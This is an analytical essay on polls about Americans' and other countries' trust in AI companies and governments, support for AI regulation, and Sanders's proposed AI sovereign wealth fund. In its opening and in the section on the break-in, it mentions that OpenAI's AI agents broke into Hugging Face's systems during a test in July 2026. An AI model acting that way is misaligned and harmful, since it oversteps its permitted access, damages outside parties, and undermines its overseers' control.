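Americans grew warier of AI between 2025 and 2026, and young adults lost trust in the businesses that use it. Much of this change happened before July 2026, when AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke into an outside company during a test at OpenAI. People have paid more attention to AI since then, but none of the repeated survey questions shows that the break-in changed whom they trust to control AI.

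### What would show that an event mattered

To show that an event changed opinion, a pollster has to ask the same question of the same kind of sample shortly before and shortly after it. Changing the wording can shift answers more than most events do. Different pollsters recruit different people, and over a year many other things can change opinion. It also helps to ask, both times, a question that the event should not affect. If trust in AI companies and trust in banks both fell by eight points after an accident, the accident probably wasn't the cause.

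Few claims about AI pass this test, because pollsters often write new questions when the subject is in the news. Millman (2026), in *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI*, reports an October survey of 2,980 people by the University of Southern California (USC), in which 76% said the government was doing too little to regulate AI. The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania had found 68% in June and July. The eight-point difference is too large to be chance in samples of these sizes, and it looks like a reaction to the summer's events. But the two surveys used different panels, and USC ran its survey for a podcast about AI and data centres, which house the computers that run AI systems. If the questions about data centres came first, they may have made respondents more supportive of regulation.

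Comparing reports can mislead even when they come from the same organisation. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* found that 72% of independents thought in spring 2026 that the government had done too little, but the center's later report gives 61% for the same spring. The later report also gives 61% for the summer, so comparing that figure with the 72% in the earlier report would wrongly suggest a fall of 11 points. The later report counts people who did not name a party as independents, which may explain the discrepancy.

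The change between two polls has a larger margin of error than either poll alone, because both contribute error. If two separate polls have margins of error m₁ and m₂, the margin for the change is √(m₁² + m₂²). For two polls with margins of 3.5 points each, that is about 5 points, so a smaller change could be due to chance.

### Comparisons over a year or more

Since 2023, Gallup and Bentley University have asked Americans how much they trust businesses to use AI responsibly. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that 27% trusted them "a lot" or "some" in 2026, down from 31% in 2025 but still higher than in 2023 and 2024. Among adults under 30, trust fell from 30% to 20%, and the share with no trust at all rose from 29% to 41%. About one adult in five is under 30, so their drop alone would account for roughly half of the national decline.

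Chance could explain the four-point national fall unless Gallup interviewed at least about 1,000 people each year, or about 1,650 if its design effect was as large as in Annenberg's summer survey. The evidence for a fall among young adults is much stronger, because that fall would be statistically significant with only about 140 young respondents a year, or 240 with the same design effect.

Republicans' trust fell from 41% to 35%, the largest drop of any political group. But Pew found that Republicans were less distrustful of companies in February 2026 than in 2024. Both results could be right if Republicans' trust rose around Trump's return to office and fell afterwards.

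Gallup's longer series also shows why comparing only two readings can mislead. Nationally, the share who believed AI does more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31%, then rose to 39% in the last year, returning to about its earlier level. Among young adults, it reached a new high of 47%, up from 30% in 2023. A yearly survey can't link any of these changes to a particular event, and "businesses" includes banks and supermarkets that use AI as well as the companies that build it.

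Fox News polling covers a much longer period. In 2019, 58% of voters saw big government as the greater threat to the country's future and 35% saw Big Tech that way. By June 2026, 47% chose big government and 52% chose Big Tech, according to Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat*. The gap between the two shifted by 28 points, which is too much to be chance, and a change of president can't explain it because Trump was in office both times. But Big Tech's five-point lead in 2026 could be chance, because the margin of error for a lead in the poll of 1,002 voters was about 6 points.

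Some of Big Tech's 17-point gain may also have come from people who chose neither Big Tech nor big government in 2019. The share choosing neither fell from about 7% to 1%, while big government lost 11 points.

The seven years between the polls included a pandemic and long arguments about social media as well as the arrival of ChatGPT, and the question didn't mention AI. People can evidently come to see Big Tech as a greater threat without becoming more afraid of AI. When Fox asked voters to describe their feelings about AI, the share who said they were afraid or called it dangerous fell from 16% in 2023 to 10% in 2026, while the share who called it innovative or helpful doubled to 14%.

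### Two surveys four months apart

The Annenberg surveys come closer to a proper test. The centre interviewed 1,330 adults between February 17 and March 20, 2026, and 1,320 between June 16 and July 19. The last column gives the range for each change after allowing for chance.

| Answer | February–March | June–July | Change in points | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The government has done too little to regulate AI | 65% | 68% | +2.5 | −2.1 to +7.2 |
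| AI will have a negative impact on the United States | 42% | 39% | −2.4 | −7.2 to +2.4 |
| Opposed to new data centres in their area | 49% | 61% | +11.8 | +6.9 to +16.6 |

Only the change on data centres is clearly real. Most of the respondents (1,241) took part both times. Among them, the share who wanted more regulation rose by 3.4 points, but the uncertainty range (−0.3 to +7.1) still includes no change.

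The parties moved in the same direction. The share who said the government had done too little rose from 77% to 80% among Democrats and from 53% to 58% among Republicans. Both changes could be due to chance, since the margin is about 6 points for Democrats and 8 for Republicans. Still, there is no sign here of the opposite shifts Pew found in confidence in the government. Opposition to data centres rose by 12 points among Democrats and 15 among Republicans, well beyond what chance would explain in either party.

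The national figure for AI's expected impact barely moved between the two surveys, but many respondents must have changed their minds or answered carelessly in one of them. The correlation between people's answers in the two surveys was 0.64, where 1 would mean that everyone had kept the same position relative to others.

The surveys' timing makes them hard to connect to events. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic broke out during the first survey, so it doesn't provide a clean measure of trust before the dispute. The second survey consisted of two groups of about 660 people. One finished on June 28, two days before the government lifted its restrictions on two Anthropic models, and the other began on July 7. The Annenberg Public Policy Center reports the groups together, but comparing them would be a simple way to test whether the end of the dispute changed people's answers. With groups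 that small, only a change of about 7 points or more would be distinguishable from sampling error.

### After the break-in

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, disclosed on July 16 that someone had broken into its systems. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents on July 20, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). Annenberg had finished interviewing for its summer survey the day before, so the survey can serve only as a baseline for this event.

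Several pollsters repeated earlier questions after these events, including Quinnipiac, Fox News and the progressive polling group Navigator Research (*More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The table shows their polls alongside the events. Axios reported OpenAI's August pause, and the Associated Press reported the September pause and the White House accord.

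| 2026 | Events | Polls with repeated questions |
|---|---|---|
| March | The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic continues | Annenberg, Quinnipiac |
| June | The government restricts two Anthropic models, then lifts the restrictions | Fox News, Annenberg |
| July | 11–13: OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | Annenberg (until July 19), Fox News |
| August | 18: OpenAI says it has paused some training for two weeks | Navigator |
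| September | 12: Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls for a slower pace; by 25: OpenAI pauses training of its latest models; 29: Trump and six companies sign a voluntary accord on safety controls | Navigator, Fox News, Quinnipiac |
| October | | Navigator |

Quinnipiac found no increase in pessimism. In March, 55% of adults thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, and in September 53% did. Al-Ahed News' *Poll Finds Most Americans Concerned About AI’s Potential Threat to Humanity* dates the second poll to September 24–27 and gives its margin of error as 3.5 points. The March margin was 3.3 points, so the margin for the change is 4.8 points. The data therefore fit anything from a fall of about 7 points to a rise of about 3, so a large jump in pessimism after the July break-in is unlikely. The share of adults expecting more harm than good had risen from 44%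 to 55% between April 2025 and March 2026, before any of the summer's incidents.

This is only indirect evidence about trust, because a person can find AI useful at home and still think less of OpenAI. The Quinnipiac University Poll also found in September that 74% of respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Quinnipiac did not report the same question in March, so this result can't be used to measure a change in trust between the two polls.

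Attention to AI has changed more. Navigator asks people to choose the five issues that the president and Congress should focus on. The share who included AI was 7% in December 2025, 11% in August 2026, 16% in September and 21% in October. If Navigator interviewed about 1,000 people each time, neither of the last two rises is likely to be due to chance. The share who wanted more regulation rose from 60% in December to 66% in October. In samples of that size, this rise would be only slightly larger than chance could easily explain.

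The surveys published closest to the November 3 midterm elections reveal little about what changed. USC's survey came out the day before, but the similar question it can be compared with came from a different pollster. An October poll for ABC News and The Washington Post found that 57% considered AI bad for society, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. That poll is a useful baseline for the next one, but it can't show whether the summer made people more negative.

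### Did the incidents raise demand for state control?

When an AI company loses control of its own agents, people have a reason to want someone else in charge, and the timing of Navigator's figures fits a reaction to the incidents. The share of people naming AI as a priority rose 4 points in the eight months to August and 10 points in the next two months. But the midterm campaign was under way by then, and the Los Angeles Times reports that data centres had become a prominent issue in major races. People who name AI as a priority also don't necessarily want more control over it, since some may want the government to help the industry.

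The kind of fear the break-in might have caused was common in October. In the ABC News poll, 73% saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computer systems, 65% saw a high risk of many jobs disappearing, and one-third saw a high risk of human extinction. But people may have feared hacking just as much in spring, and many may have been thinking of criminals using AI. In September, Quinnipiac found that 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm and 33% about AI agents acting on their own. People who fear criminals have less reason to blame the company that built the AI.

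Demand for regulation was also high before the incidents. In March, 74% told Quinnipiac that the government was not doing enough to regulate AI, up from 69% in April 2025. An incident can't raise a figure that high very far, but it could make people care more about a view they already held, as Navigator's results suggest.

### Did the government's conduct lower trust in the state?

The change of president clearly affected trust in the government, but there is much less evidence that the government's actions on AI did. Labow gives no earlier figure to compare with the September AP-NORC result on Trump's handling of AI. Both AP-NORC and Quinnipiac finished interviewing before the White House accord. Navigator's October poll came after it, but the repeated questions were about priorities and regulation rather than trust, so whether the accord changed trust in either side is unknown.

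Fox's comparison is consistent with a fall in trust in the state, even though fewer voters saw big government as the greater threat in 2026 than in 2019. Voters had to choose between big government and Big Tech, so a voter who had become more afraid of both could switch from government to Big Tech because their fear of Big Tech had grown more.

Disappointment with the government doesn't necessarily reduce support for state control either. A science teacher in Utah complained to the Associated Press that the president was letting the companies do whatever they wanted, so she presumably wants the government to do more. When Navigator asked people in October to pick the three bodies they most trusted to regulate AI, 33% chose a new federal agency like the Food and Drug Administration and 21% chose AI companies. Asking that question again after the next incident would measure trust much more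 directly than Navigator's question about priorities does.

### Jobs and data centres

The timing of the general decline in opinion of AI fits rising fears about jobs better than it fits the summer's incidents. Between April 2025 and March 2026, the share of respondents in Quinnipiac's polls who expected AI to reduce job opportunities rose from 56% to 70%, while the share who expected more harm than good from AI rose by 11 points. Among employed people, concern that AI might make their own job obsolete rose from 21% to 30%. Gallup also found that the share of young adults expecting job losses rose by 13 points in the same year that their trust in businesses fell by 10 points.

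That doesn't prove fear for jobs lowered trust. A young person who came to dislike AI companies for another reason might also start to expect the worst about jobs. Gallup found that fear of job losses also rose nine points among people aged 45 to 59, yet it describes the fall in trust as concentrated among younger adults. If job fears were the main cause, trust should have fallen noticeably in the older group too. A pollster who interviewed the same people each year could check whether those who became worried about jobs were the ones who lost trust.

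Opposition to data centres showed the largest short-term change in any of these polls, but it seems to be partly a separate issue. Annenberg found that it rose by almost 12 points while opinions about AI's impact and regulation hardly changed. In March, when Quinnipiac University Poll asked opponents for their reasons, 72% mentioned electricity costs, 64% water use and 41% noise. People can object to all three without having a view on who should control the most capable AI systems.

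Location also matters a great deal. *Voters question whether AI's promise outweighs its risks* (Balara, 2026) reports that 71% of voters in September opposed data centres in their own area, but 52% favoured building them in remote places. Local opposition was 67% in June, 35 points ahead of support, and the lead was 40 points in July (Balara, 2026, *Cool your servers! Voters reject data centers*). The four-point rise in local opposition from June to September is about as large as chance could produce if the samples were similar.

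Data centres may harm the companies' standing relative to the government's. In USC's survey, 71% did not trust big tech companies at all to do what is best for society in developing data centres, while 59% did not trust the national government at all. In Pew's February survey on regulating and developing AI, the government got worse ratings than the companies. A campaign dominated by data centres could therefore make people more willing to back the government against the companies, even if their views of AI safety did not change.

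Larger samples would make these explanations easier to separate. If opinion is evenly divided and the design effect is like Annenberg's, each survey needs about 1,300 people for a five-point change to be statistically significant. Detecting the same change among Republicans, who were about 39% of Annenberg's sample, would take about 3,300 people per survey. Interviewing the same people both times would reduce that number.

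## Do people in other countries see it differently?

Americans have less trust in their own country to regulate AI than people in most other countries have in theirs. But when asked how well different institutions would develop and use AI, people in other rich countries rate them in much the same order as Americans do, with universities near the top and large technology companies slightly above the government.

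### Where the United States ranks

*How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) compares 25 countries that Pew surveyed in early 2025. Pew surveyed 3,605 people in the United States, nearly all of them online. Elsewhere it surveyed 28,333 adults, by phone in 13 countries, face to face in 10 and through an online panel in Australia. Pew asked how much they trusted their own country, the European Union (EU), the United States and China "to regulate the use of artificial intelligence effectively". The table shows the share of people in each selected country who answered "a lot" or "some". The median is the middle figure when all 25 countries are ranked.

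| Country surveyed | Own country | EU | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 89% | 44% | 64% | 27% |
| Indonesia | 74% | 58% | 54% | 64% |
| Israel | 72% | 54% | 70% | 22% |
| Germany | 70% | 71% | 33% | 23% |
| United Kingdom | 57% | 56% | 37% | 24% |
| Median of 25 countries | 55% | 53% | 37% | 27% |
| France | 47% | 47% | 21% | 17% |
| Nigeria | 46% | 72% | 79% | 79% |
| United States | 44% | 43% | 44% | 13% |
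| Japan | 41% | 43% | 41% | 7% |
| Greece | 22% | 38% | 37% | 34% |

Trust in one's own country is highest in India and lowest in Greece. The United States ranks 20th, but its exact rank is uncertain because chance could explain the gaps between it and France, Nigeria and Japan. It is also one of only five countries where more people distrust their own country than trust it, along with Greece, Italy, Argentina and Brazil. The American margin is three points (47% to 44%), which could be due to chance.

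*Public Opinion*, from Stanford University's institute for AI research (Stanford HAI), ranks the United States even lower than Pew does, reporting that it had the lowest trust in its own government to regulate AI. Stanford HAI draws on several international surveys, including one by Ipsos. Its ranking could differ from Pew's because of a different list of countries or a question about "your government."

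Pew's survey method may have made Americans look less trusting of their country compared with people elsewhere. Most Americans answered on a screen, while most people abroad spoke to an interviewer, and some may have been reluctant to criticise their country to a stranger. This can't be the whole explanation, because Greeks spoke to interviewers and were the most critical of all, while Australians answered through an online panel and 65% of them trusted their country.

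### Trust in foreign regulators

In the median country, 53% of people trusted the EU to regulate AI, while 37% trusted the United States and 27% trusted China. Americans trusted the EU about as much as they trusted their own country.

These answers seem to depend heavily on what people think of the foreign power overall. In Turkey, 57% of people with a favourable view of the United States trusted it to regulate AI, compared with 12% of those with an unfavourable view. Trust also varied with political leaning. In Australia, 53% of people on the right and 15% of those on the left trusted the United States on AI. In Germany, 43% of people who favoured the right-wing populist party AfD trusted the EU, compared with 78% of everyone else.

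Some people may also have been judging whether a country is powerful enough to regulate AI. Nigerians were far more likely to trust the United States, China or the EU than their own country. They could think well of their government and still doubt that it could make a company in California change its product. Greeks also trusted all three more than their own country, but they rated none of them highly, so a low opinion of the Greek state is a more likely reason.

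### Companies and governments compared

Unlike Pew, *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) asked about companies. It surveyed 48,340 people online in 47 countries between November 2024 and mid-January 2025, so the American answers date from the last weeks of Joe Biden's presidency. University of Melbourne researchers carried out the study, and KPMG, an accounting and consulting firm, helped pay for it.

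Respondents rated their confidence in five kinds of institution to develop and use AI "in the best interests of the public". Universities and healthcare institutions scored highest, with at least 78% of people reporting moderate or high confidence in them. The table shows the other three.

| Institution | Advanced economies: moderate or high confidence | High only | Emerging economies: moderate or high confidence | High only |
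|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big technology companies | 64% | 30% | 84% | 55% |
| Commercial organisations | 60% | 23% | 75% | 39% |
| Government | 58% | 26% | 65% | 39% |

In both advanced and emerging economies, more people had confidence in big technology companies than in government, whether or not the count includes moderate confidence. The gap was 19 points in emerging economies and 6 in advanced ones. Government did not always rank last, since more people in advanced economies had high confidence in it than in commercial organisations such as banks and retailers.

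In the United States, Italy, Spain, Japan and nine other countries, at least half of people lacked confidence in the government. Between 46% and 60% of Americans had confidence in big technology companies, so Americans, too, probably had more confidence in the companies than in the government.

The companies' lead in other rich countries is surprising, because most of the companies are foreign there. The researchers' examples of big technology companies were all American or Chinese, including Apple, Google, OpenAI, Huawei and Tencent. People usually trust companies from their own country more. Edelman (2026), a communications firm that runs a yearly trust survey, found that 75% of Canadians trusted companies based in Canada and 44% trusted foreign ones. In Germany the figures were 63% and 34%. If people in these countries were rating their own AI companies, the companies' lead over government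 might be larger.

People also tend to rate companies above governments on subjects other than AI. In Edelman's survey, people considered business more competent and more ethical than government, the media and non-profit organisations. *People trust businesses more than governments with new tech like AI* (Barrett, 2024) reported a similar result for new technology from an earlier Edelman survey. The reputation of business in general may therefore explain much of how people rate AI companies.

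Neither Pew nor the Melbourne researchers asked people to choose between their government and the companies. When Americans have to choose, far more pick the government, even though they usually rate the companies higher when they rate each separately. These two surveys don't show whether the same would happen in Germany or Japan.

### Possible reasons for the differences

In most of the countries Pew surveyed, people who support the governing party were more likely to trust their country to regulate AI, so this pattern is not unique to the United States. It probably can't explain why trust is 26 points higher in Germany than in the United States, since both countries have many voters who oppose the government.

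General trust in institutions is an obvious explanation, and India seems to fit it. Thirty-five percent of Indian adults told Pew they had heard or read nothing about AI, yet 89% trusted India to regulate it. At least 24% must therefore have trusted India to regulate AI without having heard of it, which can only have reflected their confidence in India.

The explanation fits other countries poorly. Edelman gives each country a score for average trust in business, government, the media and non-profit organisations. In the 20 countries that both Edelman and Pew surveyed, the correlation between this score and trust in one's own country to regulate AI is 0.43. Without India and Indonesia, it is almost zero. Germans have little trust in institutions (44 out of 100) but a lot of trust in Germany to regulate AI, while the reverse is true of Nigerians. A score for government alone might match Pew's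 results better, because Edelman's average can be high in a country where people trust businesses but not the government.

Optimism about AI is somewhat more closely related to trust. In 19 countries, people who were more excited than concerned about AI were more likely to trust their country to regulate it. In Greece, 51% of the excited group trusted their country to do so, compared with 16% of the concerned group. Countries where more people were mainly concerned also tended to have fewer people who trusted their own country (the correlation is −0.51, or −0.42 without India and Indonesia). But Australians were about as concerned as Americans (49% and 50% were mainly concerned) and were 21 points more likely to trust their country. Optimism may not cause trust, since people who expect their government to control AI have less reason to worry about it.

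Experience of AI regulation is probably not a major cause of the differences between countries, because few people knew of any. In the Melbourne survey, 83% were not aware of any law or policy on AI in their country. In the Czech Republic only 5% were aware of one, although the EU had already adopted its AI Act, a broad law that applies there. The Act also applies in Greece and Germany, which are 48 points apart in Pew's survey. Experience of regulation in general could still matter. Someone who has seen the state keep food and medicines safe may expect it to manage AI too, but these surveys did not measure that.

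People can also trust their country to regulate AI without being satisfied with its current rules. In the Melbourne study, similar shares of Germans (33%) and Americans (29%) thought current rules and safeguards were adequate, but Germans were far more likely to tell Pew that they trusted their country to regulate AI. Many Germans seem to think their country can regulate AI well but hasn't done so yet.

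### Answers from authoritarian states

The Melbourne study included China, which Pew did not survey, and found some of the highest confidence in government there, at up to 90%. This figure is hard to interpret because people may approve of how the state handles AI, may have heard little criticism of it, or may worry about who will see their answers.

Pollsters also can't always ask the same questions in China as elsewhere. Edelman includes China in its general trust score but did not collect data there on several of its more pointed questions, such as how well the government brings divided groups together and whether recent events had lowered people's trust in national leaders. Readers who see only the general score would not know that these questions were left out.

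Fear of the state probably doesn't fully explain the Chinese figures. More than 90% of people in China also had moderate or high confidence in big technology companies, at least as many as had that much confidence in the government. Criticising Tencent may feel risky too, but the share with moderate or high confidence in these companies was also above 90% in India, which holds competitive elections. Enthusiasm for AI probably raises confidence in both the government and companies. In the Melbourne survey, 69% of people in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its risks, compared with 35% in the United States.

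The samples may further raise the figures for poorer countries. The Melbourne researchers surveyed people online and found that university graduates and people with high incomes trusted AI more. In countries where many people are rarely online, an internet panel is likely to include too many people from both groups.

Researchers can use a list experiment to estimate how many people hide their views. They show one random group three harmless statements and ask only how many each person agrees with. A second group sees the same three plus a sensitive one, such as "I trust the government to control AI", and answers the same question, so nobody has to reveal which statements they agree with. If the first group agrees with 1.5 statements on average and the second with 2.1, about 60% of people agree with the sensitive one (2.1 − 1.5 = 0.6). If 90% agreed when asked directly, the 30-point difference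 would suggest that many people hid their views. The method needs large samples because differences in how people answer the harmless statements make the estimate less precise.

### Does trust in regulation mean support for state ownership?

High trust in a country's ability to regulate AI doesn't show that people want more regulation, let alone state ownership of AI companies. India had the highest trust in Pew's survey, but in the Melbourne survey of 47 countries, it was the only one where fewer than half of people (48%) thought AI regulation was needed. Most Indians in that survey thought there was already too much regulation. The seven-country study *Governing Artificial Intelligence* likewise found that trust in government did not predict support for regulation.

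Confidence in the government to develop and use AI is more closely related to ownership, because a state that took over an AI company would have to do both. Government ranked last on this measure in both advanced and emerging economies. That is a reason to doubt that people abroad would want the state to run these companies, though it is not proof. Someone might have little confidence in the government to develop AI and still want the public to own shares and receive the profits.

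People also seem to want companies to take part in regulation. When the University of Melbourne and KPMG asked who should regulate AI, 76% agreed with international laws, 71% with regulation by government and industry together, 69% with the government or existing regulators, 65% with the industry itself and 64% with a new independent regulator. Respondents judged each option separately, and some may have agreed with all of them out of habit, so the order is weak evidence of what they prefer. The researchers also asked each person to consider one type of AI, so many were thinking of ordinary uses such as hiring or medical diagnosis. Still, if the public were eager for state control, fewer people would probably have agreed with letting the industry regulate itself.

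Nationalization would also mean something different in most of these countries than in the United States. The German government, for example, can't seize OpenAI, but it could buy shares in an American company, build a German one, or regulate both. A person who trusts Germany to regulate AI could prefer any of the three.

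## Would Americans support public ownership of AI companies?

In a June 2026 Verasight poll, about two-thirds of Americans supported making AI companies transfer half their stock to a publicly owned fund. But in a CNBC poll reported in July, only 19% of voters thought it appropriate for the federal government to own part of American companies. People seem to favor sharing in AI's profits much more than government ownership. No published national poll appears to have asked whether the government should nationalize AI companies or run AI development itself.

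### The Sanders bill

On June 18, 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, which would make AI companies pay a one-time tax in stock. The shares would go into a sovereign wealth fund, a government-owned investment fund. Alaska has had one for 50 years, and in 2025 it paid residents $1,000 each.

The fund would end up with half of each company. A company with 100 million shares would have to issue another 100 million for the fund. Existing owners would keep their shares, but a founder who had owned 20% would now own 10%. Whenever the company issued more shares, for example to pay its staff, it would owe the fund an equal number. A company that gave the fund too few shares would have to hand over enough stock to raise the fund's stake to 60%.

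Besides companies that build AI models, the bill covers businesses with more than $200 million in annual sales from AI data centres, computer chips for AI or advanced robotics. A company such as Google, which also sells advertising, would have to separate its AI business from the rest within 90 days.

Sanders estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion and could send every American $1,000 a year, according to Fortune (2026). The bill lets Congress spend 5% of the fund's value each year, which would be $350 billion. Payments of $1,000 to about 340 million people would use almost all of that, leaving little for the health care, education and housing that the bill also mentions. The bill doesn't require the fund to sell shares. Without sales, most of the cash would have to come from dividends, which companies that lose money rarely pay.

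The public's control would be more certain than its income. A seven-member commission would vote the fund's shares and appoint as many directors as those shares allowed. The fund would receive half of every class of stock, including any with extra votes, so it could block any decision that needed a majority of shareholders. It would also usually win votes, since the other shareholders would rarely all vote against it. The president would nominate the commissioners from lists drawn up by congressional leaders, and could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or misconduct.

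Control could also reduce the income, because the fund's directors could put worker welfare, public safety and the environment ahead of the company's profits. Financial Express' *Tech layoffs are surging* quotes a warning from the research group Windfall Trust that a fund's duty to earn money for citizens can conflict with its aim of influencing the most capable AI systems. Someone who supports the bill for the $1,000 might not want directors who would accept lower profits.

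Sanders argues that AI owes its value to books, computer code and conversations that the public created, so the public should share the proceeds. Critics call the bill a seizure of private property that would discourage investment and drive AI development abroad, according to The Next Web's *Most Americans now say the public should own half of the big*. The bill would tax some companies as American even if they moved their headquarters overseas, but it could not stop investors from starting new companies abroad.

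In *Sovereign Wealth Fund Tax on AI Companies Unveiled by Sanders*, Mollenkamp (2026) considered Sanders's bill unlikely to become law under Republicans. The current Congress ends in early January 2027, and Sanders will have to reintroduce the bill if it has not passed by then.

### Talk of a federal stake

President Trump said on June 5 that the government might take stakes in companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had already suggested a government stake to officials in private. In April, Altman also outlined a public wealth fund to give citizens a share of the growth from AI. He later spoke with Senator Bernie Sanders about how their ideas overlapped.

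These were only talks, and Lichtenberg doesn't give the size or price of the stakes or say who would vote the shares. When the government took a stake in the chipmaker Intel in August 2025, White House adviser Kevin Hassett said it did not plan to interfere in the companies whose shares it held, according to The Washington Times (2025). But the administration later used its golden share in U.S. Steel to keep a plant open, so such assurances are weak evidence of how it would treat an AI company.

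| Proposal | Owner of the shares | Who votes them | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders's bill | A public fund, with 50% | An independent commission | Up to 5% of the fund's value each year |
| Altman's public wealth fund | A public fund | Not specified | A share of the growth from AI |
| The stakes Trump discussed | The federal government | Not specified | Not specified |

Only Sanders's bill would clearly give a public body control. Altman's proposal offers money, and the stakes Trump discussed could provide either or both.

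How the government gets its shares also matters. Under Sanders's bill, it would take them as a tax and pay nothing, but if it bought new shares, public money would go to the company. Lichtenberg reports that OpenAI projected a loss of $14 billion for 2026, and warns that stakes in companies losing so much money would amount to a bailout. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, objected to public ownership, arguing that nationalization would speed up the merging of corporate and government power.

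### Verasight's experiment

Verasight tested the stock transfer with and without Sanders's name, and offered respondents four possible answers.

| Answer | "A Senator" (849 people) | Sanders named (841 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly support | 21% | 24% |
| Somewhat support | 48% | 40% |
| Somewhat oppose | 20% | 21% |
| Strongly oppose | 12% | 15% |
| **Total support** | **69%** | **64%** |

Sanders's name may have reduced support for the proposal, or the five-point gap may be due to chance. The standard error measures the typical size of a chance difference between two groups. For simple random samples, it is √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂), where p₁ and p₂ are the shares in favour and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of people. Here, it is √(0.69 × 0.31/849 + 0.64 × 0.36/841), or about 2.3 points.

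Weighting widens Verasight's margin of error by about 17%, and increasing the standard error of the gap by the same proportion brings it to about 2.7 points. The 95% range for the gap is 5 ± 5.3 points, from almost no effect to a loss of about 10 points. If the name made no difference, a gap at least this large would still appear in about 6% of such experiments. The result suggests that Sanders's name lowered support but doesn't establish it. Verasight would have needed about 1,900 people in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting a true five-point effect.

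When Verasight named Sanders, the share of people who "somewhat" supported the proposal fell by eight points. This drop is clearer because it exceeds the margin of error for that difference, about 5.5 points. Strong support and strong opposition each rose by three points, so his name may have made opinions firmer on both sides. But comparing four answers makes it more likely that one will show a large difference by chance.

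According to Verasight, 82% of Democrats, 77% of independents and 59% of Republicans supported the transfer when the question didn't name Sanders. These figures look too high for a total of 69%. Republicans would have to make up about 44% of the sample even if everyone else was an independent, and more if some were Democrats. The party figures are therefore best treated as approximate.

When Verasight named Sanders, a self-described socialist, as the source of the proposal, 48% of Republicans still supported it, 11 points fewer than when he was not named. If Republicans made up about 40% of the sample, that drop alone would lower overall support by more than 4 points, which is almost the whole gap. The Republican drop is also slightly larger than chance would usually produce in groups of that size.

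Support among adults under 30 was 81% without Sanders's name and 69% with it. With perhaps 170 adults under 30 in each half of the sample, the margin of error for that difference is nearly 11 points, so the 12-point drop is only weak evidence that his name reduced their support.

### How firm is the support?

The majorities in both halves of the sample are too large to be due to chance, but they may have been smaller if the survey had offered a "not sure" answer. In the same survey, 35% said they were unsure who should have the final say in safety disputes. If 35% had also been unsure about the stock transfer, and the rest had split as they did in the version without Sanders's name, supporters would have outnumbered opponents 45% to 20% but would not have been a majority.

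The order of the questions may also have increased support for the proposal. Respondents had already answered questions about job losses, cyberattacks and humans losing control of AI. Just before asking about the stock transfer, Verasight asked whether AI companies had improved or worsened respondents' own finances. Only 25% said the companies had worsened them and 63% said the companies had made no difference, but 87% were at least somewhat concerned about AI causing job losses. Many people may therefore see a public fund as insurance against future losses rather than compensation for past ones.

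Some news reports described the transfer in harsher terms than the survey did. Financial Express reported support for "forcing" companies to hand over stock, and The Next Web warned that the word "forced" could affect answers. The survey used the milder word "require". However, it gave respondents no argument against the proposal and no information about how it might affect investment.

Respondents also had no milder policy to compare with the stock transfer. In a June 2026 AIPI survey, when the choice was between a temporary ban on building more powerful AI and no regulation of AI systems, 63% chose the ban and 17% chose no regulation. But when the alternative was mandatory safety measures, 21% chose the ban and 66% chose the safety measures. The stock transfer might similarly lose much of its support if respondents could instead choose a tax on AI companies' profits or a smaller public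 stake.

### The government as an owner

The CNBC poll found far less support for public ownership than Verasight's survey did. Opinion Today (2026) reports that 19% of voters thought it appropriate for the federal government to own a portion of US companies, 49% thought it was not and 32% were undecided. Only 28% of those with an opinion approved, so the share of undecided voters can't explain the difference.

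CNBC asked about companies in general, not AI companies, and about government ownership rather than a fund owned by the public. It also asked whether ownership was appropriate, not whether people supported a specific proposal. Any of these differences could have lowered the figure. The phrase "the federal government" may have made people think of politicians running businesses, while "owned by the American public" made them think of their own share. But CNBC and Verasight surveyed different groups, so the comparison can't show how much the wording mattered.

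In an August 2025 poll, Plymouth Union Public Research asked 600 people whether the government should have a stake in companies that are part of national security and receive taxpayer support. The Washington Times reports that 62% said yes. Respondents may have thought it fair for taxpayers to get something for their money, a reason that wouldn't apply to an AI company without government support.

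The August 2025 poll, taken shortly after Trump announced a government stake in Intel, found that 83% of Republicans favoured such stakes and 51% of Democrats opposed them. Verasight's survey found the reverse, with Democrats much more favourable than Republicans to a public stake, even when Sanders wasn't named. The proposals differ in more than who backed them, but neither party seems to have a fixed view of public ownership.

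### Utilities, break-ups and public laboratories

People can also support strong measures against AI companies without wanting the government to own them. Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's *Americans want Antimonopoly AI Regulations, Public AI Capacity* (2023) tested support for several such measures in a September 2023 survey of 1,006 adults.

| Measure | All | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|
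| A federal agency to regulate AI | 62% | 54% | 76% |
| Regulating big tech companies as public utilities | 76% | 73% | 80% |
| Breaking up the big AI companies | 68% | 67% | 71% |
| A publicly run AI hub to compete with them | 73% | 69% | 84% |

Under the utility proposal, companies would stay private but have to charge uniform prices and give small businesses equal access. It was more popular than a federal agency to regulate AI, although someone would have to enforce the utility rules. The wording is a likely reason, since the agency question included no arguments, while the utility question began with the statement that three companies had "captured the market for processing power". The break-up question was more balanced, with an argument for each side, and 68% still said yes.

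The proposed hub is the closest of these ideas to government-run AI development. But the survey described it as a place where scientists could work and businesses could find an alternative to private AI, not as a government laboratory building the most capable systems. A respondent could want a public alternative to OpenAI's products without wanting the government to take over OpenAI.

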